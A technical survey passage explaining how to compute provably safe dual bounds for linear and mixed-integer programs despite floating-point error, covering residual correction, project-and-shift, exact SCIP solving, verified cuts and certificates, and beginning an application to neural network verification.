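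The loss in the bound depends on the solution rather than on the variable box. If the variables have only lower limits and the same solution x stays optimal, the perturbation lowers the bound by Σⱼ tⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ). Here x₁ + x₂ is 1/3, so t = 0.001 lowers the bound by about 0.00033, though the solver's upward error happened to offset part of this. For this reason Jansson suggests treating a very large finite limit as infinite. In this example, with upper limits of 10⁶, residual correction gave a bound of about −399.67. Ignoring those limits and solving once more gives 0.33307.

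Lurupa, Keil's implementation, starts with perturbations of roughly the solver's tolerance times the size of the terms in each dual equation. It increases only the perturbations whose sign conditions failed, since any unnecessary increase would weaken the bound.

### Data known only within intervals

The same theorem covers a family of LPs in which the variable limits are fixed but each entry of A, the row limits and c can lie anywhere in a given interval. The program evaluates the residuals and the bound with these intervals instead of single numbers. If the sign conditions hold throughout, the result is a lower bound for every LP in the family. If there are free variables, the box of multipliers must contain an exact solution of the equations they impose for every choice of data in the intervals.

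This is useful when the data are measurements. A solver that works in exact fractions cannot do the same directly, because it solves one LP with one set of coefficients.

### Tests on the Netlib problems

Keil and Jansson (2006), in *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, tested the method on problems with up to 15,695 variables and 16,675 constraints. They used the free solver lp_solve with its default settings and chose the problems for which Ordóñez and Freund had estimated the distance to ill-posedness. Keil's earlier summary gives the number of problems as 89, but the published tables have 87 because lp_solve had not solved the other two after 24 hours, even in their original form.

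The method found 76 finite lower bounds. The median relative difference between the bound and the approximate optimum was 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Since lp_solve stops at a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, Keil and Jansson consider this about as accurate as one could expect. Computing a lower bound took a median of half the time needed to solve the original LP. One round of the loop was enough for 65 problems, and four needed no perturbation. A few bounds were much looser. On the problem TUFF, the method took 14 rounds to prove a bound of 0.2868, while the approximate optimum was about 0.2921.

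The bounds also depended heavily on the LP solver. With an older version of lp_solve, the lower bound for SC50B was −737 instead of −70, and for SC105 it was about −2 × 10¹³ instead of −52. All of these bounds are valid, but the older solver's multipliers were too inaccurate to give useful bounds.

To test interval data, Keil and Jansson multiplied the problem parameters by the interval [1 − 10⁻⁶, 1 + 10⁻⁶]. Their tables show finite lower bounds for 74 of the 87 families. When the method found only a lower bound, the relative gap between that bound and the approximate optimum above it was typically 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. For 25FV47, for example, the bound fell from 5,501.8 to 5,501.3.

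Other rigorous software of the time had difficulty with far smaller problems. Keil compared several programs on random LPs, with a limit of one hour each. On 36 problems with ten variables, Lurupa solved every one in under 0.01 seconds, while GlobSol, an interval-based global optimiser, solved three. On nine problems with 500 variables, Lurupa needed at most 29.2 seconds, while perPlex, which uses exact fractions to check another solver's solution, finished none. Keil's thesis, which also tested newer exact solvers, found that whether interval or exact methods are faster depends on the problem.

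### Why ill-posed problems fail

The loop needs room to perturb the costs. Keil's thesis makes this precise through the distance to dual infeasibility, the size of the smallest change in the data that leaves the dual with no feasible solution. The distance is positive exactly when two conditions hold:

- Some dual feasible solution satisfies every sign condition strictly, including those on the multipliers of finite variable limits.
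- The dual equations of the free variables are linearly independent.

If the distance is positive and the computations are accurate enough, the loop succeeds in one round. If the distance is zero, there may be no perturbation, however small, that works.

Many textbooks create this problem by replacing a free variable x with p − q, where p and q are at least 0. In the example with 3x ≥ 1, the dual conditions then become 3λ ≤ 1 for p and −3λ ≤ −1 for q, so λ must equal 1/3. Step 2 lowers the objective coefficients of both p and q by t. Increasing p and q by the same amount leaves x unchanged but now reduces the objective by 2t per unit, so the perturbed problem has no finite minimum for any t > 0. Keeping x free avoids the problem because the program can enclose 1/3 in a box.

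The Netlib results mostly agree with this theory. All 66 problems with a positive estimated distance to dual infeasibility received a finite lower bound, compared with 10 of the 21 problems with an estimated distance of zero. Ten of the eleven failures reached the limit of 31 rounds. Keil and Jansson suspect that the distance was not really zero for the ten successes, since Ordóñez and Freund computed it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

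Some ill-posed problems can still have a safe bound even without known limits that contain every feasible solution. According to Keil's thesis, it is enough for the user to prove that the limits contain feasible solutions with objective values arbitrarily close to the minimum. In the split problem, p and q can be arbitrarily large, but the optimal solution is p = 1/3, q = 0, so limits of 0 and 1 suffice. With λ = 0.3334, the residuals are 0.0002 for p and −0.0002 for q, and residual correction gives a valid bound of 0.3332.

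### Project-and-shift: the set-up

Steffy and Wolter designed project-and-shift for branch-and-bound, where a solver needs thousands of bounds for closely related LPs. The solver does the slow exact computations once, at the root of the search tree.

To describe the method, write every constraint as a row of the form aᵀx ≥ b, and treat each finite variable limit as another such row. The vector λ now contains a multiplier for every row. It is dual feasible if λ ≥ 0 and r = Aᵀλ − c = 0, and the bound is then bᵀλ. The set-up has three steps:

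1. Choose a set S of rows whose coefficient vectors span the whole n-dimensional space. Let A_S be the matrix of these rows.
2. Compute an LU factorisation of A_Sᵀ in exact fractions. This splits the matrix into triangular factors, which make it quick to solve equations with different right-hand sides.
3. Find an exact dual feasible solution λ\* whose multipliers are strictly positive for every row in S. Steffy and Wolter call it an S-interior point.

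S could validly include every row, but the repair changes only the multipliers in S, and a tiny change to some of them can noticeably weaken the bound. If x ≤ 10⁶ is one of the rows, raising its multiplier by 10⁻⁹ lowers the bound by 0.001. One of the choices Steffy and Wolter tested therefore keeps only the rows that hold with equality at the root's optimal solution.

To find the interior point, an exact solver solves another LP over λ and a number δ, maximising δ subject to Aᵀλ = c, λ ≥ 0 and λᵢ ≥ δ for every row i in S. A fixed upper limit keeps δ finite. Steffy and Wolter also tried to optimise bᵀλ\* at the same time, but this often pushed δ to zero, which makes the point unusable. This happened on 17 of the 59 test problems when the original objective had a weight of 0.1, and on two when the weight was 0.0001. Maximising δ first and improving the objective afterwards avoids the conflict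 but requires a second exact solve.

### The repair at each node

At a node of the search tree, branching has tightened some right-hand sides from b to b′ and may have added rows. Any dual feasible solution from the root remains feasible, because the right-hand sides do not appear in the dual constraints and each new row can have a multiplier of zero. Given the floating-point solver's multipliers λ̃ for the node, the program does the following in exact arithmetic:

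1. Set any negative entries of λ̃ to zero and compute the residual r = Aᵀλ̃ − c, with the new rows included.
2. Solve A_Sᵀw = −r with the stored factorisation, and let v be λ̃ with w added to the entries in S. This is the projection.
3. Replace v by (1 − θ)v + θλ\*, with the smallest θ between 0 and 1 that leaves no negative entry. This is the shift.
4. Return the value of these multipliers for the node's right-hand sides.

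If v has no negative entry, θ is zero. Otherwise it is the largest value of −vᵢ/(λ\*ᵢ − vᵢ) over the negative entries.

The result is always dual feasible, even if λ̃ is inaccurate. After the projection, v and λ\* both satisfy the dual equations exactly, so any weighted average of them does too. The entries of λ̃ are non-negative and w changes only those in S, so v can be negative only in S. Since λ\* is strictly positive there, a large enough θ makes every entry of the average non-negative.

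### The two-variable example without upper limits

In the two-variable example, the rows are 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Dual feasibility requires 3λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 and 3λ₁ + λ₃ = 1. The solver returns λ = (0.3334, 0, 0), so r = (0.0002, 0.0002).

At the optimal solution (1/3, 0), the first and third rows hold with equality, so let S contain them. The equations for w are 3w₁ = −0.0002 and 3w₁ + w₃ = −0.0002, which give w₁ = −0.0002/3 and w₃ = 0. The first multiplier becomes 0.3334 − 0.0002/3, which is exactly 1/3. No entry is negative, so no shift is needed, and the bound equals the true minimum of 1/3.

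The shift is needed if S instead contains the rows x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The projection then gives (0.3334, −0.0002, −0.0002), which satisfies the equations but has two negative entries. The interior point that maximises δ is (0, 1, 1). Shifting towards this point by the smallest sufficient θ, 0.0002/1.0002 = 1/5001, gives the multipliers (1/3, 0, 0). The bound is again 1/3 because the shift stops as soon as the negative multipliers reach zero. In larger problems, the repaired multipliers are usually feasible but slightly suboptimal.

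### How much the repair can lose

Steffy and Wolter also prove a limit on the loss, which they state for maximisation. For minimisation, let z̃ be the value of the solver's multipliers at the node, z\* the value of λ\* at the root, and d the smallest entry of λ\* in S. If z̃ ≥ z\*, the repaired bound is at least

z̃ − (1/d) · maxᵢ max(−wᵢ, 0) · (z̃ − z\*) − max(−b′ᵀw, 0).

The second term limits the effect of the shift, because θ is at most the largest decrease in any multiplier, divided by d. The last term accounts for the projection. If z̃ is below z\*, the program can use z\* as the bound instead, since λ\* is feasible at every node.

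In the example with the shift, d = 1, the largest decrease is 0.0002, z̃ − z\* is 0.3334, and the projection does not change the objective. The formula guarantees a bound of at least 0.33333332.

Variable limits enter the formula only through the right-hand sides of the rows in S, so a missing limit causes no problem. The formula also explains the choice of interior point. Small entries in λ\* make d small, which can force a large shift, and a poor objective value makes each unit of shift loosen the bound more.

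### How often the conditions hold

Steffy and Wolter checked three conditions at the root of each of their 59 test problems.

| Condition | Problems |
|---|---|
| All variables have finite lower and upper limits | 28 |
| An interior ray exists | 48 |
| An interior point exists | 57 |

An interior ray is a direction in which all the multipliers in S increase while Aᵀλ stays the same. Adding a large enough multiple of it to v also removes negative entries, so it can replace the interior point. An interior ray always exists when every variable has finite bounds. Raising the multipliers of xⱼ ≥ lⱼ and xⱼ ≤ uⱼ equally leaves Aᵀλ unchanged, and raising one more than the other can offset any increase in the other rows' multipliers. If an interior ray exists, so does an interior point, because adding the ray to any dual feasible solution produces one. The converse is false because a bounded dual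 feasible region can have an interior point but has no rays.

An interior point for some spanning set S exists exactly when A has full column rank and no multiplier is zero in every dual feasible solution. This is the same condition as Keil's positive distance to dual infeasibility, apart from differences in how the constraints are written. The two methods therefore fail on essentially the same problems, except when the condition holds by a margin too small to detect in floating-point arithmetic. The condition held for 57 of Steffy and Wolter's 59 problems but only 66 of Keil and Jansson's 87 Netlib problems. The choice of test sets probably explains much of this difference, since Netlib consists mainly of LPs that had given solvers trouble.

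Infeasible subproblems need a variation of the method. If an interior ray is available, the program can repair an approximate Farkas vector by projecting it so that Aᵀλ = 0 and then adding the ray. Alternatively, it can repair approximate multipliers whose bound exceeds the value of the best known solution. This needs only an interior point, but the solver must already have a solution, or some other proven limit on the optimal value, to compare with.

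### Moving to the interior with intervals

*Fast and Accurate Bounds on Linear Programs* (Althaus and Dumitriu, 2009) presents a related method that uses as few exact fractions as possible. The method first identifies the inequalities that every feasible solution satisfies with equality. It then looks for a feasible solution as far as possible from the limits of the other inequalities, so that small errors cannot violate them. Most of the remaining work uses interval arithmetic. Their later article, *Certifying feasibility and objective value of linear programs*, also covers safe bounds on the objective value.

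Because the method treats forced equalities separately, it can handle problems in which project-and-shift finds no interior point. Steffy and Wolter point out that the method must solve an auxiliary problem for each bound and can still fail for numerical reasons. They suggest combining the two approaches by identifying the equalities once at the root and replacing some of project-and-shift's exact arithmetic with interval arithmetic.

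### Rescaling the multipliers

A simpler repair works if every variable is at least 0, has no upper limit and has a positive cost. Dual feasibility then requires Aᵀλ ≤ c. If the largest ratio (Aᵀλ)ⱼ/cⱼ is σ > 1, dividing all the multipliers by σ restores every inequality and also divides the bound by σ. In the two-variable example, σ is 1.0002, so the bound falls from 0.3334 to exactly 1/3.

This suits cutting-stock problems, which ask for the smallest number of rolls from which a factory can cut all the pieces it needs. The LP has one variable for each pattern, or way of cutting a roll, and its value is the number of rolls cut that way. There may be too many patterns to list, so the solver starts with a few and repeatedly searches for another whose dual constraint is violated. This search, called pricing, also finds the worst violation.

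Suppose each roll has length 10, and the factory needs ten pieces of length 4 and twelve of length 3. The optimal multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25, and the LP minimum is 10 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.25 = 8. If the solver returns 0.5 and 0.2501, its bound is 8.0012. Since the number of rolls is an integer, rounding up would give a bound of nine. But eight rolls suffice, with six cut into lengths 4, 3 and 3, and two into lengths 4 and 4. The 4, 3, 3 pattern has the worst ratio, 0.5 + 2 × 0.2501 = 1.0002. Dividing the multipliers by this ratio lowers the bound to about 7.9996, which correctly rounds up to 8.

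The pricing search must not miss a worse pattern. The solver in *A Branch-and-Cut-and-Price Algorithm for Cutting Stock and Related Problems* (da Silva and Schouery, 2023) therefore searches with fixed-point numbers and uses numerically safe dual bounds to decide what to prune. Rescaling works in few cases, because no finite σ removes the violation if a variable has zero cost and a positive residual.

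### What each method requires

| Method | Condition for a finite bound | Work for each bound | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correction | A finite limit wherever the residual needs one | One matrix–vector product, rounded both ways | Variable box and interval arithmetic |
| Perturbing and re-solving | Room to perturb the dual constraints | Usually one more LP solve, plus an interval linear system if there are free variables | Interval arithmetic and any interval linear solver |
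| Project-and-shift | An exact interior point at the root | An exact residual and an exact solve with stored factors | Exact arithmetic |
| Rescaling | Non-negative variables with positive costs | A search for the worst ratio and a division | The search and the rounding |

The methods also differ in how easily others can check their results. Project-and-shift produces a vector of fractions. A checker only has to confirm that the entries are non-negative and that Aᵀλ equals c, so the check does not depend on the exact LP solver or the factorisation being correct. Jansson's method is almost as easy to check if there are no free variables. If there are, the checker must also confirm that the box contains an exact solution of the equations for those variables. Errors in such software do occur. In Keil's comparison, the interval-based constraint solver iCOs declared three solvable problems infeasible.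 For a cutting-stock bound, the checker has to solve the pricing problem again, because there are too many patterns to check one by one.

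## What do safe bounds cost in exact mixed-integer solvers?

When all variables have finite limits, residual correction makes a branch-and-bound search about a third slower. Project-and-shift and exact LP solves take several times as long, so exact solvers use them only where residual correction fails or gives too weak a bound.

### Combining fast and exact arithmetic

The solver in *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* stores each problem twice, once in exact fractions and once in floating-point numbers, but keeps a single search tree. It processes each subproblem as follows:

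1. A floating-point LP solver computes an approximate solution and multipliers.
2. A repair method turns the multipliers into a safe dual bound or a proof of infeasibility.
3. If the safe bound is at least the value of the best known solution, the solver prunes the subproblem. This comparison has no tolerance.
4. If the approximate solution is nearly integral, the solver solves the LP again in exact arithmetic. It accepts a new solution only if the exact values satisfy every condition.
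5. Otherwise, the solver branches on a fractional variable.

Solving every LP exactly would be simpler and give the tightest bounds, but the slowdown is greater in branch-and-bound than on separate LPs. On a large collection of separate LPs, the exact solver QSopt_ex took on average only two to five times as long as floating-point solvers. In branch-and-bound, a subproblem usually differs from its parent by one variable limit, so a floating-point solver that starts from the parent's solution often needs only a few steps. An exact solver can start from the same solution, but it still has to compute the final solution in fractions, which can take longer than all the other steps.

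The solver does not need an exact bound for most subproblems. If the best known solution has value 100 and a subproblem's true minimum is 112, a safe bound of 111.9 justifies pruning as well as the exact value does. If the true minimum is 90, the solver has to branch whatever the bound is, and the children can inherit a bound from their parent.

### When the solver needs an exact LP

The exact mode described in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* uses residual correction and project-and-shift, and solves the LP exactly if they fail. By default, it also solves the LP exactly in these situations:

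- The floating-point bound is close to the value needed for pruning, so a small loss could change the decision.
- The floating-point solution is nearly integral, so it may lead to a new best solution.
- All integer variables have fixed values, so the solver can no longer branch on them.
- The solver has to decide whether the problem is unbounded.
- The solver has finished the root or reached depth 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The subproblems below can then inherit a tight bound.

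The best schedule for the periodic exact LP solves depends on the rest of the solver. An earlier version, described in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming*, solved an exact LP at every fifth level of the tree. It also switched off residual correction on any problem where fewer than 20% of the attempts succeeded.

The *Hybrid Branch-and-Bound* solver offers another option between repair and a full exact solve. An LP solver returns a basis, which specifies the equations that determine the solution and the multipliers. The hybrid solver can solve the equations for the multipliers in exact fractions and check whether the result is dual feasible. If it is, it gives a safe bound; otherwise, the subproblem keeps its parent's bound and the hybrid solver branches. Fixing more variables often removes the numerical difficulty further down the tree.

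### The loss at the root

Steffy and Wolter measured the relative difference between the exact LP minimum and the bound from project-and-shift at the root of 59 problems. They varied the interior point and the set S of rows whose multipliers the repair may change.

| Method | No loss | Up to 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | Above 10⁻³ | No finite bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows tight at the optimum, largest smallest multiplier | 19 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2.7 s |
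| Same rows, then a better objective value | 18 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.1 s |
| All rows, largest smallest multiplier | 12 | 38 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 s |
| Exact LP | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 s |

The fastest variant weakened the bound by at most one part in a billion on 51 of the 59 problems. Spending more time on the interior point reduced the number of larger losses from six to two, but brought no net benefit over the whole search.

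At the root, project-and-shift took about twice as long as solving the LP exactly. Its set-up, which the solver does only once per search, includes solving at least one LP exactly. The means understate the differences because Steffy and Wolter rounded times below one second up to one second, which affected more than half of the problems.

### Times over whole search trees

Within 24 hours, all three safe methods solved 24 of the 28 problems in which every variable has finite limits. The table compares their geometric mean times with that of ordinary floating-point branch-and-bound.

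| Bounding method | Mean time | Relative to floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point, no guarantee | 58.4 s | 1.0 |
| Residual correction | 77.0 s | 1.3 |
| Project-and-shift | 385.0 s | 6.6 |
| Exact LP at every subproblem | 510.4 s | 8.7 |

Project-and-shift does better against exact LPs when the test includes problems with missing variable limits. On the 49 problems solved by every tested version of both methods, the fastest version of project-and-shift took 453 seconds on average and exact LPs took 846. The advantage was largest on a few problems such as dano3_5, which took 8,034 seconds with project-and-shift and 62,675 with exact LPs, although the two search trees were almost the same size. Project-and-shift was slower on air03, at 30.1 seconds against 3.4, because it needed only 21 subproblems, too few to make up for the set-up time.

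### Why a tiny loss rarely changes the search

On the same 49 problems, the search trees had a mean of 19,345 subproblems with project-and-shift and 19,169 with exact LPs, a difference of less than 1%. Steffy and Wolter do not report tree sizes for residual correction, but its short running times suggest that those trees were not much larger either.

A small loss affects pruning only when a subproblem's minimum is extremely close to the best known value. Suppose that value is 1,000 and the relative loss is 10⁻⁹, which is an absolute loss of 0.000001. The exact bound and the safe bound lead to different decisions only if the minimum is at least 1,000 but less than 1,000.000001. If the subproblems' minima are spread evenly over a range of 100, about one in a hundred million falls in that interval. Even then, the solver only creates two more subproblems, and their extra variable limits will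 often raise their minima enough to prune them.

This argument fails when exact ties are common. If many subproblems have a minimum of exactly 1,000, a solver that uses exact LPs can prune them all, but a safe bound even slightly below 1,000 leaves them open. If every possible objective value is a whole number, as in the cutting-stock example, the solver can avoid this by rounding the bound up.

The solver finished three of Steffy and Wolter's problems, 30:70:4_5:0_95:100, neos5 and swath1, only when it used exact LPs. It finished the first in 76.9 seconds after 190 subproblems, while all six versions of project-and-shift were still running after 24 hours, each with more than 250,000 subproblems. Steffy and Wolter do not explain this case, but ties could produce such a pattern. The average tree sizes exclude all three problems because they cover only problems that every version solved. Those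 averages show that small losses are usually harmless, but a solver still needs exact LPs for the exceptions.

### A faster exact solver

The revised solver in the *Computational Status Update* chooses between the three methods much as the *Hybrid Branch-and-Bound* solver does, but it has a faster exact LP solver, SoPlex. SoPlex solves the LP in floating point, computes the remaining errors exactly, and then solves a rescaled LP for a correction, repeating this until it can obtain an exact solution. SoPlex also made project-and-shift's set-up practical on larger problems. The revised solver dropped the original's limit, which had allowed project-and-shift only on problems with fewer than 10,000 non-zero coefficients.

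The comparison used a set of easy problems and a set of numerically difficult ones, both of which Hoen and Gleixner later examined. Among the problems that at least one version solved, the mean time fell from 128.4 to 38.8 seconds on the easy set and from 237.0 to 46.6 seconds on the difficult set. The next table shows how the revised solver used each method.

| Method | Easy: calls per 100 subproblems | Easy: share of solving time | Difficult: calls per 100 subproblems | Difficult: share of solving time |
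|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correction | 53 | 10.8% | 36 | 5.2% |
| Project-and-shift | 39 | 27.8% | 39 | 24.8% |
| Exact LP | 6 | 4.4% | 28 | 40.1% |

The original solver made 28 exact LP calls per 100 subproblems on the easy set and 52 on the difficult set. Poor numerics still make safe bounding much slower, since solving exact LPs took 40% of the time on the difficult problems.

The revised solver also changes when LP solves stop early. A floating-point LP solver can stop as soon as its bound passes the best known value, because the mixed-integer solver can then prune the subproblem. But if the best value is 10 and the LP solver stops at 10.0001, a correction of 0.001 pushes the safe bound back below 10 and prevents pruning. The revised solver therefore raises the stopping value slightly, based on earlier corrections. If the safe bound still falls short, the solver solves the LP again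 without stopping early.

With exact preprocessing and other additions, the revised solver solved 47 of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark within two hours, compared with 17 for the original.

### Cutting planes with safe rounding

The revised solver still lacked cutting planes, which are among the most effective tools in ordinary MIP solvers. An important type is the Gomory mixed-integer cut. Suppose the constraints imply x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.5, where x₁ is an integer and x₂ is continuous and non-negative. Then every solution also satisfies x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 2. This cut removes the fractional point (2.5, 0) but no point where x₁ is an integer. In general, if the right-hand side is b with fractional part f, the cut is

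x₁ − x₂/(1 − f) ≤ ⌊b⌋.

A tiny rounding error in b can make the cut invalid. If the true b is 3 but the computer calculates 2.9999999, the formula gives x₁ − 10⁷x₂ ≤ 2. This excludes (3, 0), which may be the optimal solution.

Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, adapted an earlier method for avoiding such errors to the exact solver. Their program adds up constraints with approximate multipliers and uses directed rounding at every step. When it rounds a coefficient, it increases the right-hand side by the largest possible effect of the change. For example, if x is at least −5, the program can replace (1/3)x with 0.333x on the left of a "≤" constraint if it adds about 0.0017 to the right. How much this weakens the constraint depends on the size of the variable limits, as in residual correction, but each variable in a cut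 needs only one finite limit.

These safe cuts were almost as strong as floating-point cuts. Eifler and Gleixner measured how far the solver closed the gap between the first LP bound and the best known solution. At the root, safe cuts closed 15.2% of the gap and floating-point cuts closed 16.1%. After two hours, safe cuts had raised the share closed from 48.5% to 58.5% in the exact solver, while floating-point cuts had raised it from 54.3% to 65.3% in a floating-point solver with otherwise similar features.

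The main difficulty was that rounded coefficients often have very large denominators, which slowed the exact LP solver and sometimes made it fail. Eifler and Gleixner therefore relaxed the cuts slightly further so that no denominator exceeded 2¹⁷ (131,072). The table covers 396 runs, three for each of 132 benchmark problems. Its times are means over the runs that at least one setting solved.

| Setting | Runs solved | Mean time | Part spent on exact LPs |
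|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 130 | 1,121 s | 7.1 s |
| Safe cuts | 152 | 914 s | 18.7 s |
| Safe cuts with small denominators | 158 | 821 s | 11.1 s |

Here, deliberately giving up some tightness made the solver faster. Floating-point cuts still helped more, raising the number of solved runs from 164 to 203. Eifler and Gleixner suspect that part of the difference comes from the absence of tolerances. Unlike an ordinary solver, an exact one cannot ignore a shortfall of 10⁻⁸ when it prunes. They also found that frequent exact LP solves slowed the solver drastically once it used cuts, so they ran these solves only when necessary.

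### How often floating-point decisions are already correct

An ordinary solver's decisions are usually correct, which helps explain why repairs that need little computation succeed so often. Hoen and Gleixner found that every decision they checked was correct on 55 of the 57 easy problems. On the 50 difficult problems, the count was 25 with the original order of variables and constraints and 27 after they shuffled it. Some of these searches did not finish within the three-hour limit, so the result covers only the decisions made by then.

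The errors can be large when they occur. On the problem bernd2, SCIP reported a minimum of about 11,209, but the exact value is about 113,091. SCIP's floating-point solutions violated the constraints slightly, and no exact solution with the same integer values existed.

The checks took more computation when problems had unbounded variables, because more decisions needed an exact LP. On the easy set, 2.85% of decisions needed one overall, compared with 29.89% on the problems with unbounded variables, where floating-point tests confirmed only 65.18% of decisions. On the difficult set, the share needing an exact LP was 0.27% overall and 3.86% on the problems with unbounded variables.

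Hoen and Gleixner suggest using these checks to build an exact solver around an ordinary one. The ordinary solver would run first, then a second program would verify its decisions and continue the search wherever one was wrong. So far, their program can check only plain branch-and-bound, without cutting planes or extensive preprocessing.

### Proof files for a whole search

One set of multipliers proves a bound for one LP, but a proof for a MIP must cover the whole search tree. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced the VIPR format for such proofs. A VIPR file lists statements that a checker can verify in order, without reconstructing the tree. Each statement is an assumption or follows from earlier statements in one of three ways: adding weighted constraints, rounding a limit on an integer expression, or combining two cases that cover every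 possibility.

One of their examples proves that no integers x₁ and x₂ satisfy

2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2 and −x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 3.

The certificate considers three cases:

- If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, then 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 0, which contradicts the first constraint.
- If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1, then −x₁ + 6x₂ ≥ 6, which contradicts the third constraint.
- If x₁ ≥ 1, the second constraint gives x₂ ≥ 1/4, and so x₂ ≥ 1 because x₂ is an integer. Adding the second constraint, three times the third and −14 times x₂ ≥ 1 gives 0 ≤ −3, a contradiction.

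The checker combines the first two cases to rule out x₁ ≤ 0. Since x₁ must be at most 0 or at least 1, the third case completes the proof. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) formally defines when a VIPR certificate is valid, and general-purpose logic solvers can use this definition to check certificates.

Safe cuts need an additional step, because the sum of the weighted constraints does not exactly match the rounded coefficients. In an example from Eifler and Gleixner, the exact sum is (14/3)x₂ ≤ 11/3, but the solver rounds it to 5x₂ ≤ 5. If x₂ is at most 4, adding one third of x₂ ≤ 4 to the exact sum gives the rounded inequality. A separate program, viprcomp, can fill in such terms after the search, so the solver does not have to spend time on most of them.

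Writing a certificate takes longer than checking it. In the *Computational Status Update*, certificates increased the mean solving time from 32.6 to 65.6 seconds on easy problems and from 41.6 to 63.0 on difficult ones. Checking took less than a second on average. Part of the extra time comes from residual correction, which normally computes only the value of a bound. For a certificate, the solver must also compute and write the corrected multipliers. Writing, completing and checking certificates added 57.7% to the time on 49 benchmark problems solved with safe cuts.

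Certificates can also reveal errors when the final answer is correct. The original exact solver correctly reported that the problem x_4 had no solution, but the certificate showed that the solver's reasoning was wrong.

### The exact mode of SCIP 10

In SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, a user turns on exact solving before loading a problem and requests a certificate by naming an output file. SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode* explains that the certificate is incomplete under the default settings because cuts are on, so the user has to run viprcomp before checking it. SCIP's release notes up to version 10.1.0 list small fixes to the exact mode but no new bounding method.

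*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* compares SCIP's exact mode with two floating-point versions on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark. One of these is a reduced version that lacks every feature the exact mode lacks. Each problem had three runs of up to two hours.

| Version | Runs solved | Mean time on the 153 runs all versions solved | Mean number of subproblems on those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798.2 s | 8,463 |
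| Floating point, reduced | 235 | 223.0 s | 3,322 |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 118.2 s | 1,273 |

The exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the reduced version and explored about 2.5 times as many subproblems. Dividing the two ratios suggests that each subproblem took only about 1.4 times as long, so most of the slowdown came from larger search trees.

Steffy and Wolter found that tree sizes hardly changed, but they compared two exact methods with each other, so their finding does not contradict this one. The SCIP developers attribute the larger trees to several causes. Exact solutions are harder to find, so the solver takes longer to find a good value to prune against. It must also completely close the gap between its bound and its best solution. It also cannot use some deductions that an ordinary solver makes while choosing a branching variable, because they come from unsafe floating-point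 LPs.

### What the favourable results depend on

Several features of the benchmark problems keep the overhead of safe bounds low. Steffy and Wolter included only problems that floating-point SCIP could solve by plain branch-and-bound within two hours. Eifler and Gleixner included only problems that SCIP's default version could solve in that time. Neither test shows how the methods perform on problems too large for an ordinary solver.

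The constraint matrices are also mostly sparse, meaning that each constraint involves few variables. Sparsity speeds up residual correction, and it speeds up exact factorisation even more, because eliminating variables in a dense matrix creates many long fractions.

Residual correction weakens the bound only slightly when variable ranges are small, as in p0033 and stein27, two fully bounded problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. Project-and-shift depends less on these ranges, but its set-up is worthwhile only when many related LPs share it. For a single LP, the root measurements suggest that solving it exactly is the better choice if residual correction gives too weak a bound.

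Branch-and-bound also tolerates weak bounds well, because the solver can split a subproblem again when its bound falls just short of the required value. A program that relies on a single LP bound cannot do this, so even a slightly weaker bound can make its proof fail.

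## How does the correction apply to neural network verification?

Residual correction suits the linear programs used in neural network verification because every variable in them has finite bounds. Their layered structure also lets software recompute almost all the multipliers instead of taking them from the solver, which leaves errors far smaller than the solver's tolerance. The idea was slow to spread from integer programming to neural network verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) surveyed the field and found no work that applied exact or conservative MIP solvers to neural networks.

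Each layer of a neural network first applies an affine function, which multiplies the layer's inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces each negative result with zero. A classifier's last layer gives a score for every possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), the most-studied property of such networks is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the output.

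### The verification LP

Let z stand for the values that enter a layer's ReLUs and a for the values that leave them. Layer k computes

z_k = W_k a_{k−1} + d_k and a_k = max(z_k, 0),

where a₀ is the input x. The permitted inputs form a box, typically all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. The objective is the margin, which is the right label's score minus one wrong label's score. It equals wᵀa + w₀, where a holds the values that leave the last hidden layer. There is one such problem for each wrong label, so a classifier with ten labels needs nine.

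The affine layers are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need approximating. Suppose a program has proved that a neuron's z always lies between l and u. Its ReLU then falls into one of three cases.

| Neuron | Condition | Constraints in the LP |
|---|---|---|
| Active | l ≥ 0 | a = z |
| Inactive | u ≤ 0 | a = 0 |
| Undecided | l < 0 < u | a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ s(z − l), with s = u/(u − l) |

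The three inequalities for an undecided neuron enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name triangle relaxation. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives the complete LP.

The LP's minimum can be lower than the network's, because the triangle relaxation contains points that no ReLU can produce. A verifier may therefore fail to prove a true property even in exact arithmetic. But a positive LP minimum always proves the property, and so does a positive safe dual bound on that minimum.

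### Residual correction, neuron by neuron

The problem specifies finite limits on the inputs. Each z lies between l and u, and each a lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). Every variable therefore has finite limits, so residual correction always gives a finite bound once the program has set any multipliers with the wrong sign to zero.

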